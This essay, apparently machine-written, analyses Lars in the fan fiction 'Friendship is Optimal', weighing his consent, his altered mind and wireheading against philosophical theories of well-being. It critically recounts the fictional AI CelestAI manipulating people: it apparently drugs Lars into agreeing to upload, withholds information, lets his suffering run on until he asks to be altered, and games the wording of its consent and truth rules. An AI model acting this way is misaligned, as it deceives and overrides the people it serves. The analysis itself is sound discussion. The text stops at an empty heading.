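# Lars in Friendship is Optimal: an uploaded life of simple pleasures

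## Who is Lars, and what happens to him in the story?

*Friendship is Optimal* is a science-fiction fan fiction novella that a writer using the pen name Iceman published in November 2012. Much of it takes place in or around an online game based on the television cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. CelestAI, the artificial intelligence that runs the game, looks like the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia. It persuades almost everyone on Earth to give up their bodies and live in the game as ponies. One of them is Lars, a businessman at the company that built CelestAI, who finds ponies girlish and CelestAI unbearable. He ends up as a pony named Hoppy Times and spends most of his days getting drunk and having sex.

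Readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, helped edit the draft before Iceman released the story in instalments on FIMFiction, an archive of pony fan fiction. Iceman wrote it partly to draw attention to AI research and safety, according to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal*, a readers' guide to the plot and its devices. CelestAI bears no malice, but its instructions cover only humans. Soon after the last person outside the game dies, it starts turning the Earth into computer hardware. It then moves on to other galaxies and destroys the civilizations that do not fit its definition of a human. The ponies in the game will probably never find out about this.

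TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, the companion page for readers' opinions, reports that some readers needed to be told that all this is cosmic horror rather than wish-fulfilment. Their mistake is understandable, since the essay *Varieties of Doom* calls the novella "quasi-utopian", and very little goes badly for Lars and the other people inside the game once they have settled in.

In a 2023 post, Iceman disowned much of the theory of AI behind the story, but Lars's part of the plot does not depend heavily on that theory. It needs a machine that can read a mind, and some rules about what the machine may do with what it finds. The post's remarks on AI systems describe those of 2023. By late 2026, AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

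### CelestAI's goal and its rules

The toy company Hasbro commissions the game from Hofvarpnir Studios, a firm run by Hanna, one of the world's leading AI researchers. Hanna gives CelestAI a single goal, to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies". A person's values here are whatever the person cares about, which may include more than pleasure. The goal includes ponies because Hasbro is paying for the game. TV Tropes faults Hanna for accepting this, because she is rich enough to build any AI she thinks necessary but is in too much of a hurry to think of doing so.

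Hanna also writes restrictions into CelestAI, and these are the ones that matter for Lars:

- CelestAI may not upload anyone who has not agreed to it.
- It may not alter anyone's mind without agreement either. The person must want the change at a fundamental level and must say so aloud or in writing.
- To current employees of Hofvarpnir it may say only what it believes to be true.

The wording does not require the agreement to be informed, or the person giving it to be in a sound state of mind. CelestAI may not coerce people, but its programmed definition of coercion lets it arrange their circumstances until uploading looks like their best remaining option. Outsiders also have no guarantee that it will tell them the truth. CelestAI tells Lars that it will say whatever gets the most people to upload, within Hanna's limits, and that its only reason for seldom lying outright is that people who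 distrust it might refuse.

The truth rule also doesn't require CelestAI to volunteer information. Lars learns in passing that a stranger came close to releasing a rival AI six months earlier. When he asks why nobody at the company heard about it, CelestAI answers that telling them would not have brought in any more ponies.

Uploading, which the story calls emigrating to Equestria, means scanning a brain, destroying it in the process, and running the mind in a pony's body. Every upload also changes the mind in some ways. TV Tropes lists instant command of the new body, a feel for ponies' social gestures, and a sense that ponies are attractive. The new arrival then lives in a shard, a private part of the virtual world that CelestAI builds and populates around one person or a few. According to *Varieties of Doom*, even if a superintelligence were entirely kind, humans would be worse than it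 at everything, and nobody would have any reason to put up with their company. It treats shards as an answer to this problem, because CelestAI creates a social circle tailored to each person.

### The conversation in Hanna's office

Lars's first long talk with CelestAI fills the fifth chapter, titled *Что выдержит рынок?* ("What will the market bear?") in the Russian translation. Hanna has been missing for a week, and the police know only that she left Germany for Osaka. In her office, Lars steels himself to log in on her ponypad, the tablet on which people play the game. Hanna built CelestAI, and Lars's job was to decide where the money went. He hates dealing with CelestAI, but he remembers that it has to tell the truth to staff.

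CelestAI tells Lars that Hanna has uploaded and is now a pony called Princess Luna. She did this because of one of her own safeguards, which required CelestAI to shut down if the chief executive of Hofvarpnir named Hanna ordered it to, even under duress. Many powerful people stood to lose from mass emigration and could have forced her to give the order. Hanna no longer has that job or that name, so CelestAI no longer has to obey her.

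More than 900 people have already uploaded. The first were already dying, and 129 of them signed after CelestAI told them that they had a 5 percent chance of surviving. The fourteenth was the first whose mind came through intact, and after the fortieth CelestAI put the odds of success at 95 percent. Twenty-three people died in the process. Later uploads included people who knew enough to build a competing AI and whom nobody would miss. Lars notices CelestAI saying that it *decided* to upload them. CelestAI calmly confirms that it decides people will upload and then they agree, and adds that everyone eventually will.

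Lars does not believe that last part. He thinks you cannot get people to do such a thing just by talking to them, and he points out that those who have uploaded so far are the terminally ill, computer nerds, pony fans, a Hasbro executive who had already arranged to have himself frozen after death, and Hanna. Searching for the phrase Hanna would have used, he accuses CelestAI of selection bias. The objection is fair and probably his best, since a group of desperate and enthusiastic people is poor evidence about anyone else.

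CelestAI replies that it uses a general method, which is to go through a person's whole life, find what the person most craves and lacks, and offer that. The samples it shows on the screen (smiling friends, heaps of food, a pair of flirtatious mares) only strengthen Lars's view that the offer is for fans. When it mentions the world's surplus of men over women, about two and a half percent, he takes this as an admission that the market is tiny. He would be happy to see society rid of its nerds, and even happier if CelestAI is also protecting the world from worse AIs.

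So Lars tells CelestAI to try persuading him. It says what it would show him if it wanted another pony, and the screen fills with a party. About twenty ponies stand around a huge keg, most of them drinking from red plastic cups. A pegasus the colour of red ale, with a beer mug as his cutie mark (the emblem on a pony's flank), bumps hooves with another stallion in a collar. Each has a good-looking mare on his foreleg. Off to one side, a unicorn drains an enormous mug she holds up by magic.

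Lars somehow knows that the pegasus is meant to be him. He admits to himself that he would love to be at that party, especially if he could go to bed with both mares afterwards. But he doesn't want to become a pony and have sex with other ponies, let alone pay the $15,000 that the procedure costs anyone who is not Japanese.

The keg party is the closest the chapter comes to showing what CelestAI thinks Lars wants. When he asks whether this is really what it would use on him, CelestAI reminds him that it can tell employees only what it believes, so the scene is some evidence of its view. But CelestAI chose the scene to persuade Lars to upload, and what a man most craves and lacks could be a small part of what he cares about. Lars takes the exchange as proof that CelestAI is hopeless at lying, and he grows more certain that it will never win over normal people.

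Money persuades Lars. CelestAI has already agreed terms with the Japanese government and, behind Lars's back, with Hasbro. Japan gets 40 percent of each fee and exclusive access to the service for a year, and Hasbro gets 30 percent. CelestAI argues that the high price makes the service look respectable. A free gift from a superhuman machine would remind people of films in which the machine turns out to be evil, whereas an expensive procedure backed by an advanced country looks like a premium product. CelestAI also says that relatives will buy ponypads to stay in touch with those who have left, and that the price will drop sharply after the first year. It suggests that Lars do the sums himself.

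Lars shuts his eyes and does. He leaves out the nerds. The rich countries have about three million cancer patients, and perhaps one in ten would accept life as a pony. Insurers would much prefer one modest payment to a long and costly course of treatment, so perhaps it is one in five, or roughly half a million people a year. Once the Japanese deal runs out, Hasbro and Hofvarpnir would each take $4,000 a head:

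500,000 × $4,000 = $2 billion a year

Ponypads would add about $25 million more. Lars puts Hasbro's present earnings at about $4 billion a year, so a third of its income would soon come from uploading people with cancer. That helps explain why Hasbro signed. CelestAI will announce the service in a week, and the chapter ends with Lars smiling as he imagines the billions in his pocket.

By then, a speaker that cannot lie to him has told him that it intends to upload every human being and that it settles the outcome before people choose. He backs the plan anyway because he is sure it will not work on anyone like him.

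### Life as Hoppy Times

According to TV Tropes, Lars goes along with the scheme for the money and because he can take the credit for it. The site classes Lars, who relied heavily on being normal, as a kind of everyman, included to show how CelestAI could manipulate an average person who cares about wealth and status.

The fortune turns out to be of little use, because there is less and less to buy as people leave for Equestria, including those who did the necessary and unrewarding jobs. Lars complains that it does him no good "if I don't get to spend it making myself happy". At an Equestria Experience center, where people can visit the virtual world or emigrate to it, a furious restaurant owner destroys a statue of the cartoon character Pinkie Pie with a frying pan and then threatens Lars with the pan. CelestAI will only talk to Lars at a center, and it calls him Hoppy Times while he is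 still human, which makes him even angrier. He agrees to upload while drunk on CelestAI's virtual beer. The standard changes that come with uploading are evidently not enough for him, because he has a terrible first month and then asks CelestAI to alter his mind so that he will enjoy being a pony.

After that he gets more or less what he was promised on the screen in Hanna's office. TV Tropes describes him as a hedonist who spends most of his time drinking and having sex. His shard has close to 100 mares for every stallion, and an uploaded human can have any pony in his shard, as a partner or just to warm the bed. CelestAI designs the inhabitants of a shard to be happy with their lives and to do what they do willingly, and Iceman has said that it values them as highly as it values humans. TV Tropes nonetheless lists the arrangement as a variant of sexual slavery, on the grounds that the ponies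 exist only to satisfy the person at the center of the shard.

A life like this would eventually do him harm on Earth, but in Equestria everyone has perfect health, and a pony who "dies" wakes up in hospital after some pain. CelestAI has removed the more tedious bodily functions but kept eating and sex because people enjoy them, and nobody becomes pregnant without wanting to. He can also live this way for as long as he likes. Equestria grows for hundreds of millions of years and hardly anyone tires of it, partly because residents can have their boredom removed. They can also have their intelligence or memory increased if that would satisfy their values. TV Tropes doesn't mention Hoppy Times asking for any of these changes.

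Going by TV Tropes' summary, readers have to judge for themselves whether Lars's life is narrow or repetitive. "Hedonist" is the site's label, and its summary contains no line in which the story or one of its characters describes his days that way. The only complaint it records from him as a pony is about the first month, before CelestAI changed him. A list of plot devices also inevitably simplifies a character somewhat. "Most of his time" leaves some time for other things, and the pegasus at the keg party had a friend with him as well as a mare. CelestAI's goal requires some friendship, so it could hardly leave him without company.

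David, another character the story follows, is a useful comparison. He is a lonely young man with no luck in dating, and CelestAI uses this to persuade him to upload. As the unicorn Light Sparks, he too has plenty of sex available. His shard has about 20 mares to each stallion, and soon after he arrives he sleeps with Butterscotch, a shy pony he had protected from a bully when he was still only playing the game.

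But Light Sparks also studies. New ponies can use their bodies at once, but he has to learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he values starting from scratch, as TV Tropes suggests. He works on magical puzzles, and the solution to one refers to the Konami Code, an old video-game cheat. CelestAI awards points called bits for all sorts of achievements, and he once notices that an epiphany earned him four times as many as a particularly good round of sex. He wonders whether that means the epiphany will make him four times as happy. CelestAI does not rank his studies above the drinking and the mares in the other shard, because it cannot judge anyone morally and built both lives to suit the minds it had scanned.

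## Did Lars freely agree to upload and to have his mind changed?

Lars agrees twice, first to upload and then, about a month later, to let CelestAI change his mind so that he will enjoy being a pony. Hanna's rules require him to say yes both times, and he does. Doctors and courts usually also require that the person know what he is agreeing to, be in a fit state to decide, and not have been coerced or manipulated into it.

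### One virtual beer

As his fortune buys less and less, Lars goes to an Equestria Experience center to talk to CelestAI. According to TV Tropes, he gets so angry during the conversation that smoke literally comes out of his ears. He then gets drunk on one of CelestAI's virtual beers and agrees to upload.

One beer shouldn't do that to a man who likes drinking. The story hints that CelestAI injected a large amount of alcohol into his bloodstream to make him easier to manipulate. If so, the beer was a cover for drugging him. TV Tropes comments that most legal and ethical systems would not count his answer as consent, and this seems right even without the injection. Uploading destroys the brain, so Lars could not take back his answer the next morning. CelestAI could have let him sober up and asked again. It didn't, which suggests it thought he was less likely to say yes when sober.

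Lars was not sober when he agreed to upload, but he was reasonably well informed. CelestAI had told him in Hanna's office that it meant to upload everyone, and the keg party it showed him there was a fair preview of how he would eventually live. However, he did not know that he would hate being a pony and would go on hating it until CelestAI altered his mind. CelestAI evidently expected this and did not tell him, which Hanna's truth rule allowed.

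### The terrible month

After a miserable first month in Equestria, Lars learns that CelestAI could have changed him so that he enjoyed being a pony, but that he would have refused if it had offered at the start. He asks why CelestAI didn't arrange for him to decide for himself that he wanted the change. CelestAI stares at him, and Lars swears as he realises that it has done so.

The month let CelestAI satisfy Hanna's rule that a person must want such a change at a fundamental level. Lars did not want it on his first day, so getting him to say yes then would not have been enough. A month of unhappiness made him want it. TV Tropes describes CelestAI as generally doing its best to lessen mental suffering in Equestria, but CelestAI let Lars's suffering continue for as long as it was useful.

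CelestAI sometimes adjusts the world to avoid changing people's minds. Its ponies are vegetarian, for example, but anyone who misses meat can eat plants that taste like it. Nothing similar would have worked for Lars, because he disliked being a pony, and CelestAI's goal doesn't allow people to be anything else. A machine with a broader goal could have given him the same parties in a human body and left his mind unchanged.

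His second agreement is still much better than his first. TV Tropes gives no sign that he was drunk, and he knew from experience what life as an unaltered pony was like. He probably also knew how CelestAI had persuaded him, since he works it out in the same conversation where he learns the change is possible. People who see through a manipulation and still want what is offered agree more freely than people who have been fooled. But Lars still could not get his human body back, which was the alternative he would have cared about most.

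### CelestAI's definition of coercion

Lars tells CelestAI that manipulating events until people upload amounts to coercing them. CelestAI answers that its program's definition of coercion doesn't include putting people in a situation where their own choices make them more likely to upload.

This argument has some merit. Everybody chooses under circumstances that other people have made, and a shop that cuts its prices isn't coercing its customers. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) gives the usual distinction between threats and offers. Roughly, refusing a threat leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been, while refusing an offer does not. CelestAI never threatens Lars. It offers him a party, and he can say no and go home. The people who gave up their jobs to become ponies had their own reasons, and they had no obligation to Lars to keep the economy working.

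The phrase "than you would otherwise have been" is a problem because CelestAI has been emptying the world Lars would go home to. Suppose a developer buys and closes every shop and bus route around one stubborn householder, then offers him a fair price for his house. Each purchase was legal and the offer is generous, but the householder would be right to feel that the developer had forced him out.

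Whether "coercion" is the right word may not matter much. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp treat manipulation as a separate category, which includes changing the options a person has. Manipulation can undermine consent without amounting to coercion, depending on how hard it is to resist. So CelestAI can be right about the definition and still not have obtained proper consent. It also claims that its conduct would not count as unethical by human moral standards, though, as TV Tropes points out, it doesn't say which humans it means.

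CelestAI is also extremely hard to resist. Steven_Bukal, a LessWrong user who commented on the story for Iceman, liked how often it shows that people leave a conversation with a superintelligence in whatever state of mind the superintelligence wanted. TV Tropes cites the manipulation of Lars as evidence that CelestAI could arrange events so that almost anyone would agree to upload, however reluctant they were. A predictable choice can still be free, as when a friend knows for certain that you will accept a drink, but your friend hasn't searched through thousands of possible evenings for one that ends with you accepting. If CelestAI could have persuaded nearly any man in Lars's place, his agreement is weak evidence that uploading suited him.

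Steven_Bukal also thought that readers new to these ideas might wonder why Lars never tries to shut CelestAI down. He answered that by the time you notice a superintelligence doing something you want to stop, it is probably far too late. So Lars could refuse to upload, but he could do very little to change the conditions he faced when refusing.

### Sour grapes

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people form because their circumstances leave them little else to want. The standard discussion is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. By his own account, the fox would be no worse off if somebody took the grapes away. Elster argued against utilitarians, who judge a social arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. If the arrangement has shaped those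 wants, satisfying them is poor evidence that the arrangement is good.

Lars doesn't fit this description neatly. In Elster's account, the fox's preferences change through a process that he neither chooses nor notices. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately try to reshape their own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists do. Lars has lost his human life for good, but he spends a month hating his new one without adapting to it. He then deliberately asks for different feelings, which looks like character planning. However, CelestAI had arranged for him to ask. Elster also separates changes that people plan for themselves from changes that others engineer in them, and Lars's request had elements of both.

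Martha Nussbaum's main examples in *Women and Human Development* (2000) are women in India. One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but she also seems to have seen them as part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum concludes that we can't tell whether people are being treated justly only by asking if they are satisfied. She proposes checking their lives against a list of capabilities, things that everybody should be in a position to do or be. These include bodily health, play, friendship and using practical reason to plan one's own life.

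Hoppy Times does rather well on parts of this list. His health is perfect, he has company, and hardly anyone has ever had more opportunity to play. Nussbaum asks only that people have the capabilities, so his preference for beer over planning his life wouldn't count against him. But her list also includes control over one's surroundings, and he has little control that doesn't depend on CelestAI. CelestAI does let a few residents die at their request, but only once it is convinced that death would satisfy their values.

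I don't think Lars's contentment can justify the change to his mind by itself. The worry about adaptive preferences is unusually strong here because CelestAI altered him in order to make him content, so his contentment shows only that the procedure worked. A procedure that made Vasanti content with her beatings would have produced the same evidence. Lars's contentment does give CelestAI a good reason to leave him as he now is, because changing him back would mean overriding a pony who is enjoying himself.

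### Old scores and new scores

To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose that Lars scores possible lives out of ten and that CelestAI changes only how he feels about being a pony.

| Invented scores | Human life | Pony life |
|---|---|---|
| Lars before the change | 5 | 3 |
| Lars after the change | 5 | 9 |

Lars loses 2 points from being turned into a pony if we use the old scores, and gains 4 if we use the new ones. Both sets of scores are his own, and we can't tell from the table which to use.

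A few more invented numbers show how he could get from one row to the other without choosing badly. The emptying of the Earth lowers human life from 5 to 2, so he uploads, expecting a 3. He dislikes the idea of being made to love ponies and gives that life a 2, so he would have refused the change on his first day. But ordinary pony life turns out to be a 1, and after a month of it a 2 looks attractive. He asks for the change, and the altered Lars reports a 9. At every step he took the best option he could see by his old scores, yet he ended up going from a life he had scored 5 to one he had scored 2.

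A machine that counts the later scores has a reason to bring this about. If it has to use the scores Lars has now, it can only look for the life that he rates most highly. If it may count the scores he will have afterwards, it can choose the life and also the version of Lars who rates it:

best score over all lives and all versions of Lars ≥ best score over all lives for Lars as he is

The left side can never be smaller than the right, because Lars as he is now is one of the versions. It will usually be larger, since some possible Lars is very easy to please. TV Tropes describes CelestAI as aiming for the theoretical maximum of each person's satisfaction, and it treats Lars as one would expect of a machine that counts later scores. One bad month hardly matters to such a machine if hundreds of millions of years at 9 follow it. Hanna's consent rule lets the unchanged Lars refuse, but it also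 gives CelestAI a reason to work on him until he stops refusing.

Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows what is wrong with simply adding up satisfied desires. Someone injects you with an addictive drug, so that you wake every morning with a very strong desire for more of it, and then keeps you supplied for life. You have thousands of extra desires, all satisfied, but your life is no better. Hoppy Times is better off than Parfit's addict, who gets no pleasure from the drug, but the example still gives us a reason not to treat the 9 as an improvement just because it is a bigger number.

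Counting only the old scores would also be a mistake. A man with severe depression may give every possible future a low score and refuse treatment, then, after recovering, be very glad that his family talked him into it. Most people would give his later view a lot of weight. So later scores must sometimes count, and when they count must depend partly on how the change came about. Readers of the story disagree about which ways of changing someone's preferences are legitimate.

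### Was his consent good enough?

The best case for CelestAI starts with the second agreement. By then Lars was already a pony, and he was unhappy and wanted that to change. Refusing him because CelestAI had manipulated him into asking would have left him suffering for a principle he wasn't invoking. CelestAI could also read his mind to check that he really wanted the change, which no human doctor can do. And he seems to have stuck with his decision, since TV Tropes records no complaint from him afterward.

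I find most of this convincing, but not the last point. Lars's later approval isn't good evidence, because CelestAI had made sure he would approve. However, he still disliked being a pony when he made the request, and the request was reasonable.

The upload is much harder to defend. Lars did help create the circumstances that pushed him into it, since he backed the service and expected to make billions from it. One could also argue that a sober Lars would have agreed before long, because the alternative was growing old on an emptying planet. Doctors rely on similar reasoning when they treat unconscious patients. But doctors do this because they can't ask the patient, and CelestAI could easily have waited until Lars was sober and asked him.

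A reader can think the story's humans benefited from CelestAI and still object to how it got their agreement. A commenter on a forum for another science-fiction setting, the Eldraeverse, calls them absurdly lucky to survive as minds recognizably descended from their old selves, with their values satisfied. The commenter adds that the superintelligence in that setting would happily offer people friendship and ponies too, but with "rather tighter consent rules". Lars was drunk when he agreed, so a rule against asking drunk people would have stopped his upload that day.

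## Is his life wireheading or value satisfaction?

How CelestAI got Lars's agreement doesn't settle whether the life he ended up with is a good one, because people sometimes freely agree to things that do them no good and sometimes benefit from things they were tricked into. The usual complaint about lives like his is that they are wireheading, meaning they supply pleasure directly and leave out the things that normally bring it. His daily life mostly doesn't fit that description, but the change CelestAI made to his mind comes closer.

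### Rats, wires and Nozick's machine

In the early 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University passed electric current through electrodes in rats' brains. Olds noticed that one rat kept returning to the place where it had received the current. He and Milner then gave rats a lever that switched the current on. In their 1954 paper, rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour and soon stopped when the experimenters cut the power. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy let hungry rats choose between a lever for food and a lever for current, and some of the rats starved.

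The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that electrodes like the ones in these rats may mostly produce wanting, with little enjoyment. A person could likewise spend every day drinking because they want to drink, while enjoying it little. But nothing in TV Tropes' account suggests that Lars drinks joylessly, and he asked CelestAI to let him enjoy his new life.

Larry Niven and other science-fiction writers used "wirehead" for a person addicted to an electric current in the brain. LessWrong users widened the term to cover any way of producing a good feeling without whatever the feeling normally responds to. AI researchers also use it for a system that tampers with its own reward signal.

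Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a more sophisticated version of the wire. You float in a tank while scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you believe they are real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, for three reasons: we want to do things, not just feel as if we had; we want to be a certain kind of person; and we don't want to be confined to a man-made reality.

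Value satisfaction requires more than the wire or Nozick's machine can provide. Suppose a man cares about having a loyal friend. The wire could give him the warm feeling of having one, and the machine could also make him believe he has one. But his value is satisfied only if the friend exists and is loyal. It can be satisfied even when he feels nothing, as when the friend defends him in a conversation he never hears about.

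Unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine, Lars knows where he is and decides each day what to do. David Chalmers's *Reality+* (2022) argues that virtual worlds differ from the machine in these ways, and that what happens in them can be perfectly real. Lars's companions are probably real too. When the character David uploads, CelestAI gives his companion Butterscotch her own neural network, which TV Tropes describes as making her "real". If CelestAI does the same for the mares in Lars's shard, he is drinking with other minds. Nozick's objection to a man-made reality still applies, however, because CelestAI made everything Lars will ever see.

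People may also judge the machine differently from the inside. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their lives had taken place in an experience machine and being offered the chance to leave. About half chose to stay, even when he told them that in reality they were rich artists living in Monaco. So some of the reluctance to plug in may be reluctance to give up a familiar life. That helps explain why Lars fought so hard against Equestria, but it also means we would learn little from his wish to remain there now.

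### Sweets that never make anyone fat

CelestAI denies that happiness is all it provides. In *Что выдержит рынок?*, it tells Lars that people want calm, safety, joy, beauty, compassion, harmony and much else, and that most of these things can't be reduced to happiness. It can't lie to him, so it at least believes this.

A few moments later it gives a rather different impression. Lars has complained that sex with ponies will only tempt lonely nerds, and CelestAI answers by comparing Equestria to food. Calories were scarce when humans were evolving, so a liking for sweet and fatty food served them well. Calories are now plentiful, but the tongue still responds to sugar and fat, and people have used their intelligence to make chocolate bars that taste better than anything in nature. CelestAI says it will do the same for people throughout their lives, making Equestria an enormous sugar bowl that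 they can enjoy without ever getting fat.

This sounds like a confession of wireheading. Biologists use the term "supernormal stimulus" for an artificial trigger that works better than the natural one. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, and Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands. The rod provides no food, so the chick has made a mistake.

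Someone who eats chocolate for the taste hasn't made a mistake of that kind. People have a sweet tooth because of calories, but that doesn't mean they want calories when they eat chocolate. Too much chocolate is bad for them because it damages their health, which they also care about, and Equestria removes that harm.

Friendship is harder to treat like chocolate. The pleasure of being among friends presumably evolved because allies were useful, but most people want the friends as well as the feeling, and would be upset to find that the friends were pretending. CelestAI says it traces how emotions travel through the nerves and then sets up situations to suit them. Whether that satisfies anyone's values depends on what the situations contain. A man who wants a friend gets what he cares about if CelestAI supplies one, but not if it supplies only something that triggers the feeling, like the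 red rod.

Drink and casual sex are more like chocolate than friendship. Lars presumably wants beer for its taste and its effect on him, and with wants like these there is little difference between giving him the pleasure and giving him the thing itself. He is therefore unusually easy for CelestAI to satisfy. His case is little evidence of how well it would do with someone who mainly wanted to know the truth about the universe, which CelestAI is dismantling.

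### The AI that made people smile

The stranger who nearly released a rival AI was a depressed programmer in Seattle named Robert. According to *Что выдержит рынок?*, he showed his AI a stack of photographs of smiling people and told it to make everyone else like that. He thought a happy world would make him happy too. The AI asked him about human psychology and genetics, and he answered. It then gave him a DNA sequence and the design of a protein shell, with instructions to make a virus.

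CelestAI, which had taken control of Robert's computer by this time, worked out that the virus was extremely contagious and locked the jaw muscles into a permanent smile. It would have reached every part of the world except Madagascar, which is a joke about a video game in which players try to infect every country. Lars objects that this isn't what Robert meant. CelestAI replies that Lars finds the meaning obvious because he is human and has understood smiles since childhood. Robert's AI had only some photographs and an instruction, with no information about the feelings behind the smiles. When CelestAI showed Robert what he had nearly done, he became even more depressed, which made it easy to persuade him to upload.

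The episode resembles an older argument. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training superintelligent machines to value human happiness, partly by having them recognise happy faces and voices. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

Lars really enjoys himself, whereas Robert's virus would have made nobody happier. CelestAI looks at what goes on in a mind instead of at the face. It also waited for Lars to ask before changing him, although it made sure that he would, while Robert's AI planned to infect people who had asked for nothing.

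But "ponies" played much the same role in Hanna's instructions as the photographs did in Robert's. The word was there for Hasbro's sake, not because anyone at the company had decided that humans would be better off as ponies. CelestAI took the word literally, so it had to change Lars to fit the ponies, much as the virus would have changed faces to fit the photographs. The change to his mind is the most wirehead-like thing that happens to him, because it made him like his situation without improving it.

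Even so, CelestAI could have gone much further by setting his pleasure to the maximum and leaving him lying in a field. Hoppy Times still needs a party to have a good evening, and the change only removed the dislike that had been spoiling parties for him.

### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit sorted the main answers into hedonism, desire-fulfilment theories and objective-list theories.

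Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. By that standard Lars's life is superb, because he has had one bad month and an enormous number of good years. Hedonists would also say that a wire would be better for him if it gave him more pleasure than the parties do, so they have no reason to care whether his life counts as wireheading.

The length of his life makes this conclusion harder to accept. Roger Crisp, in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), imagines a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster. The oyster has only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but it can live as long as it likes. Suppose each of Haydn's 77 years contains a million units of pleasure, and each of the oyster's years contains one:

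77 years × 1,000,000 units = 77,000,000 units

The oyster's total pleasure matches Haydn's after 77 million years, and Equestria lasts for hundreds of millions. Hoppy Times enjoys his life far more than an oyster does, but even if he didn't, adding up his pleasure over that time would make uploading well worth it. Many people still think Haydn had the better life, and conclude that pleasure can't be the only thing that counts.

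On a desire-fulfilment theory, a life goes well when the person gets what he wants. Whether Lars's life goes well therefore depends on which of his desires count, because he is getting very much what he wants now but did badly by his old desires.

Lars also liked parties before the change. The keg party in Hanna's office appealed to him while he was still human and sober, apart from the ponies and the price. Most of what he now enjoys is what he already wanted, and CelestAI gave him an actual party, so his life is much better described as value satisfaction than as wireheading. Even losing his fortune may not have frustrated him deeply, since he wanted the money mainly for the enjoyment it could buy. A man who had wanted to build a great company for its own sake would have lost more.

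Some versions of the theory count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed. Lars knows nothing about the civilizations that CelestAI destroys, and he might want them spared if he knew. In Hanna's office, he thought that protecting the world from hostile AIs was a great service to it. If he cares about strangers even slightly, CelestAI is frustrating one of his desires on a vast scale.

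Objective-list theorists think some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Guy Fletcher's 2013 list consists of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. Lars has plenty of pleasure and happiness, and he probably has friends. But TV Tropes records no achievements for him as a pony and nothing he does for anyone else. An objective-list theorist would probably call his life pleasant but short on the list's other goods, and would rate Light Sparks's life higher because he works on puzzles.

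The mares like Lars partly because CelestAI made them that way. Their affection may still be sincere, since nobody chooses what makes them fond of people. But a friend can usually be disappointed in you or leave, and a pony built to satisfy Lars may not be able to do either. If so, his friendships lack some of what people value in a friend.

Peter Railton's well-known objection to theories of this kind is that what is good for someone must be able to appeal to that person, at least if he were rational and well informed. If Lars would not care about an achievement even after understanding it fully, it is hard to see how it would benefit *him*. Objective-list theorists can answer that people often fail to care about what is good for them, but this answer is less convincing when the person has perfect health and as much time as he likes to find out what is good for him.

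### The case for engineered bliss

Some people think Lars's parties are unnecessarily complicated. In 2026 a commenter on *UtopiaBench*, a post proposing a benchmark for descriptions of good, specific and plausible futures, argued that detailed utopias rest on a mistake. If uploaded minds are conscious, designers can edit what those minds find rewarding, and AI systems do all the necessary work, then nobody needs varied experiences. People value variety and independence only because of their reward circuits, which the designers could change. The best future, in the commenter's view, would permanently set every mind to "reward = 1", except for a few AI systems that keep everything running.

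The commenter adds that brains in vats feeling bliss until the end of the universe would make a dull story. Writers need parties and puzzles to keep readers interested, so their abundance in fictional utopias is weak evidence that real people would need them. On this view, CelestAI should have increased Lars's pleasure directly instead of providing the keg.

But people also value pleasure because of how their brains work. If that makes independence dispensable, it makes pleasure dispensable too, and designers could just as well edit people to be content with nothing. In machine learning, a reward of "1" is only a number that training uses to shape behaviour, and storing a high one in memory doesn't benefit anybody. The commenter needs a further reason to think that pleasure is good in itself while independence is not.

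Probably the best argument for engineered bliss comes from the hedonist Neil Sinhababu. He argues that we learn that pleasure is good by feeling it, much as we learn that yellow is bright by looking at it, whereas our other moral beliefs come from less reliable processes. This explains why pleasure should survive when we discard other values. But accepting the argument means trusting this one impression over nearly everything else we care about. The argument also doesn't show that CelestAI should have wireheaded Lars, because Hanna told CelestAI to satisfy people's values and Lars had asked for something much more modest.

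*Wireheading Done Right*, a 2016 essay, defends a less extreme version. It starts from the idea that events have surprisingly little effect on people's long-term happiness, because their mood drifts back towards a set point. Drugs don't solve this, because they work less well each time and withdrawal brings on the opposite feeling. Electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers seem to avoid both problems, but mice and some people with such electrodes neglect food and sleep.

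The essay proposes redesigning the brain so that bliss keeps shifting from one kind to another. It distinguishes fast euphoria (as from stimulants or exercise), slow euphoria (as from a massage or opioids), and spiritual euphoria, which comes with a changed sense of the big picture. Enjoying one kind would temporarily dull the response to it and make another kind easier to reach. The essay imagines two wireheads, Link and Leona, who never suffer and never stop learning. They work with intense enthusiasm in the morning, have strange and creative experiences in the afternoon, and relax blissfully at night.

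As Hoppy Times, Lars seems to have plenty of fast and slow euphoria but none of the spiritual or philosophical kind. The essay warns that stimulant users can spend tens of hours repeating one pleasant activity, but much of its case for variety is economic. Wireheads have to produce something useful, or minds that don't care about happiness will outcompete them. Lars has no competitors and will never need a job, because CelestAI provides everything. He may still be missing better experiences, which is a reason to let him try them but not to think his present ones are worthless.

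### What readers make of the story as a whole

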